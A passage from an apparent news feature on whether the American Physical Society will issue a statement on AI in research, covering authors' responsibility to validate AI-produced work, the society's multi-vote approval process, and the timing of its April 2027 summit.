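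She says physicists agree most that anyone who signs a paper is responsible for its contents. They disagree about whether an author must understand how a model works, but she thinks an author must at least have a way to validate what it produces. This principle is hard to apply to beginners, because a student who can't find the errors in an agent's calculation can't really take responsibility for the paper, even if they sign it.

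Her warning about beginners is weaker because she hasn't tried chatbots herself. It draws on her experience as a teacher, her reading and what colleagues have told her. She also won't let a model write her emails, because the difficult ones require her to work out a tricky situation for herself. Her research group, however, is testing AI agents on Mu2e.

The statement has to pass several votes. According to APS, a subcommittee of the Panel on Public Affairs drafts it and the panel votes on the draft. The Council then comments, the Board votes, and then members have 30 days to respond. The revised text goes back to the Board for comments and to the Council for a final vote. The process can take up to a year, and some statements never pass. The Board can issue a temporary one-year statement more quickly.

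APS normally revises its statements every five years. In a little over a year, language models went from solving graduate coursework to solving nearly all of a set of unpublished research problems. A statement about what AI can do would therefore soon be out of date, but rules about credit and responsibility should last longer.

There was no sign of a public draft by early December 2026. The next summit takes place in Atlanta and online from 11 to 16 April 2027, and World Wide's *APS Global Physics Summit 2027* doesn't list any sessions on AI yet. Students offered doctoral places for that autumn will generally have to decide by 15 April, the summit's second-to-last day.
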